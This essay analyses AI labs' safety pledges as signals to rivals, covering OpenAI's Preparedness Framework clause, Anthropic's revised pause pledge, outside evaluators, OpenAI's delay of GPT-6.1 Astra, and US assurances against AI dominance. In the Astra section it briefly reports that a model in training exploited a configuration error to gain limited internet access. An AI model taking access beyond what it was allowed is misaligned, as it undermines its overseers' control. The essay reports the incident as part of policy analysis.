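OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sorts dangerous capabilities into two levels. A "High" capability significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a model with that capability. A "Critical" capability creates a new kind of danger, and OpenAI requires safeguards even during development. If OpenAI can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, it may relax its own requirements in that area. It may do so only if it announces the change, doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, keeps its safeguards stronger than the competitor's, and shares information to prove it.

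OpenAI also described the clause when it announced the framework, and Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the line "we may adjust our requirements".

OpenAI gave up nothing by writing the clause, which depends on what a rival does. But it is a poor deterrent because OpenAI ruled out any adjustment that would make the world meaningfully more dangerous, which leaves a rival little to fear. The clause works better as permission OpenAI gave itself in advance to lower its safeguards without breaking its word.

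OpenAI's safeguards must stay stronger than the competitor's, so the competitor's safeguards set the minimum. If every developer adopted the clause, each could eventually relax its safeguards until they were only slightly stronger than those of the least careful developer. A cautious rival that reads the clause learns that its own caution can't guarantee OpenAI's, because a third company might release a system with weak safeguards.

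A competitor's release can also affect OpenAI's decisions without the clause. When OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are good enough, it considers the baseline risk from other companies' models. The group only advises OpenAI's leaders, who make the decision, and the board can reverse it. Outsiders would find it hard to tell how much a rival's release had influenced any of them.

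The clause from April 2025 still appears to be the current one. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) said in a separate document on legal requirements that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach. In August, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company was revising the framework because a new model, Astra, had come close to the Critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI had said in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* classed Astra as Critical and still linked to the 2025 version. No finished revision seems to have appeared since. When a developer misses its own timetable for changing its rules, rivals have some reason to discount what it says about its future rules.

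### Pledges to pause and to be inspected

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

A company gives up little by pledging to pause until it has to keep the pledge. Keeping Anthropic's old pledge could have been very expensive, and the pledge did not depend on rivals. The new policy depends on how far behind rivals are, not on whether they hold back. A close rival can't get Anthropic to pause by being careful; it would have to fall further behind. The change therefore gives rivals little reason for restraint and makes them think it more likely that Anthropic will go ahead whatever they do.

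In Anthropic's defence, rivals may never have believed that it would stop and let them overtake it, in which case the old pledge reassured nobody. The new condition also fits Tan's point that a developer with a secure lead can take its time.

In September 2026, Amodei called for a slower pace in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. Altman agreed with Amodei and promised OpenAI would match that commitment, as Yeni Şafak reported in *Top AI leaders back Amodei's call to slow frontier development* (2026).

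This is consistent with Tan's citing both men as believers in getting there first, because someone can want to outrun careless rivals and also want to slow down alongside careful ones.

A company that admits evaluators gives up some secrecy and some control over bad news. Altman's promise also responds directly to a rival's offer, so it is better evidence that restraint can be reciprocated than anything a company does alone. But the commitment he matched was to admit evaluators, which doesn't oblige either company to delay a model because the other has delayed one. It could still make a later agreement easier by giving each company a way to show that it was keeping its word. That would require competitors to learn what the evaluators found, and companies have good commercial reasons to keep much of it private.

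### Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes the company as slowing its own releases, a more tangible sacrifice than giving up secrecy. The company pauses internal training or holds back models such as GPT-6.1 Astra when it needs more time to meet its safety standards. It also now requires safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough for its next use.

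According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* (2026), a Chinese news report on that post, one halt lasted 11 days. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a model in training used a configuration error to get limited internet access on 20 September. Closer monitoring also requires extra computing for as long as it continues, which Constantin put at about 20%.

OpenAI can't recover the lost time, so these delays resemble the sunk-cost signals that states send by mobilising troops. But OpenAI made them conditional on its own safety standards, not on what its rivals do, so they are neither a threat nor an offer. A rival that released a model the next day would not have broken any agreement.

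Rivals can still learn something about OpenAI from the delays. Suppose a careful company would hold a model back in this situation 80% of the time, and one that cared mostly about winning would do so 40% of the time, to avoid lawsuits or because the model worked badly. A rival that had been 50% confident that OpenAI was careful would now be about 67% confident. This modest gain would be smaller if the incidents had been embarrassing enough to make almost any company wait.

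There seems to be no public evidence that another developer slowed down because OpenAI did, or that one used the delay to catch up. In the example above, waiting made sense only if the chance that a rival would hold back in return was more than 18%. We can't infer from a few months of pauses, each with its own domestic reasons, whether the real chance is above a threshold like that. A developer could learn more by announcing a delay and offering to extend it if a named rival also delayed, because the rival would then have a specific offer to accept or refuse.

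### Reassuring rivals about what a winner would do

A foreign government can learn from a delay when a powerful AI system might arrive, but it may worry more about how the winner would use the system. Patell and Guest consider how the United States could show what they call restraint, meaning a decision not to threaten its adversaries' survival even if AI made that easy. They say policymakers should weigh this approach against other ways to avoid a war over AI, but they don't claim it is the best one.

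Restraint of this kind would also lower the stakes of the race. In the model of Abraham and colleagues, if a country that came second could count on getting 10 instead of 0, then with c at 10 a country would need to be only 30% sure that its rival would hold back, compared with 60% otherwise.

Patell and Guest argue that the assurance doesn't have to be perfect, because adversaries are uncertain about several things at once. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 30% chance that AI can give one country overwhelming dominance, a 50% chance that the United States would then get it, and a 40% chance that it would use it to destroy the rival's independence. Multiplied together, these give a 6% chance that the rival loses its independence this way. In the earlier example of sabotage, a government that feared a loss of 1,000 would attack if it thought the danger greater than 4%. If American promises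 lowered the 40% to 25% and changed nothing else, the total would fall to 3.75%, and the rival would hold back.

The promises would be hard to believe, though, because AI might make breaking them worthwhile. A president who would lose 5 points in reputation by breaking his word would still gain overall if doing so brought him overwhelming power worth 100. An aggressive government could therefore promise restraint, wait until it was dominant and then attack. Patell and Guest also doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if the country gained from it. Even if a president made the promise sincerely, he might change his mind once he suddenly had that much power, or his successor might not keep it.

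For this reason they also look for "foreclosure guarantees", steps that would make it difficult or impossible for the United States to destroy a rival's independence even if it later wanted to. Such a guarantee would avoid the problem of changing intentions, but the most effective versions might depend on technology that doesn't exist yet. Measures that a government could start now include diplomacy, writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the specifications for AI models, and changing the rules on war powers. A rival would struggle to check some of these, and a later government could reverse them. Patell and Guest accept that these measures would probably not fully reassure a rival that was certain both that America would gain such dominance and that America wanted to use it.

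Boasting about readiness can cancel out this reassurance. Suppose American promises have lowered the rival's estimate of the danger to 3.75%, and American companies then announce that they are close to a decisive lead. If the rival raises its estimate of the chance that dominance is possible from 30% to 40%, and of the chance that the United States would get it from 50% to 60%, its estimate of the danger goes back up to 6%.
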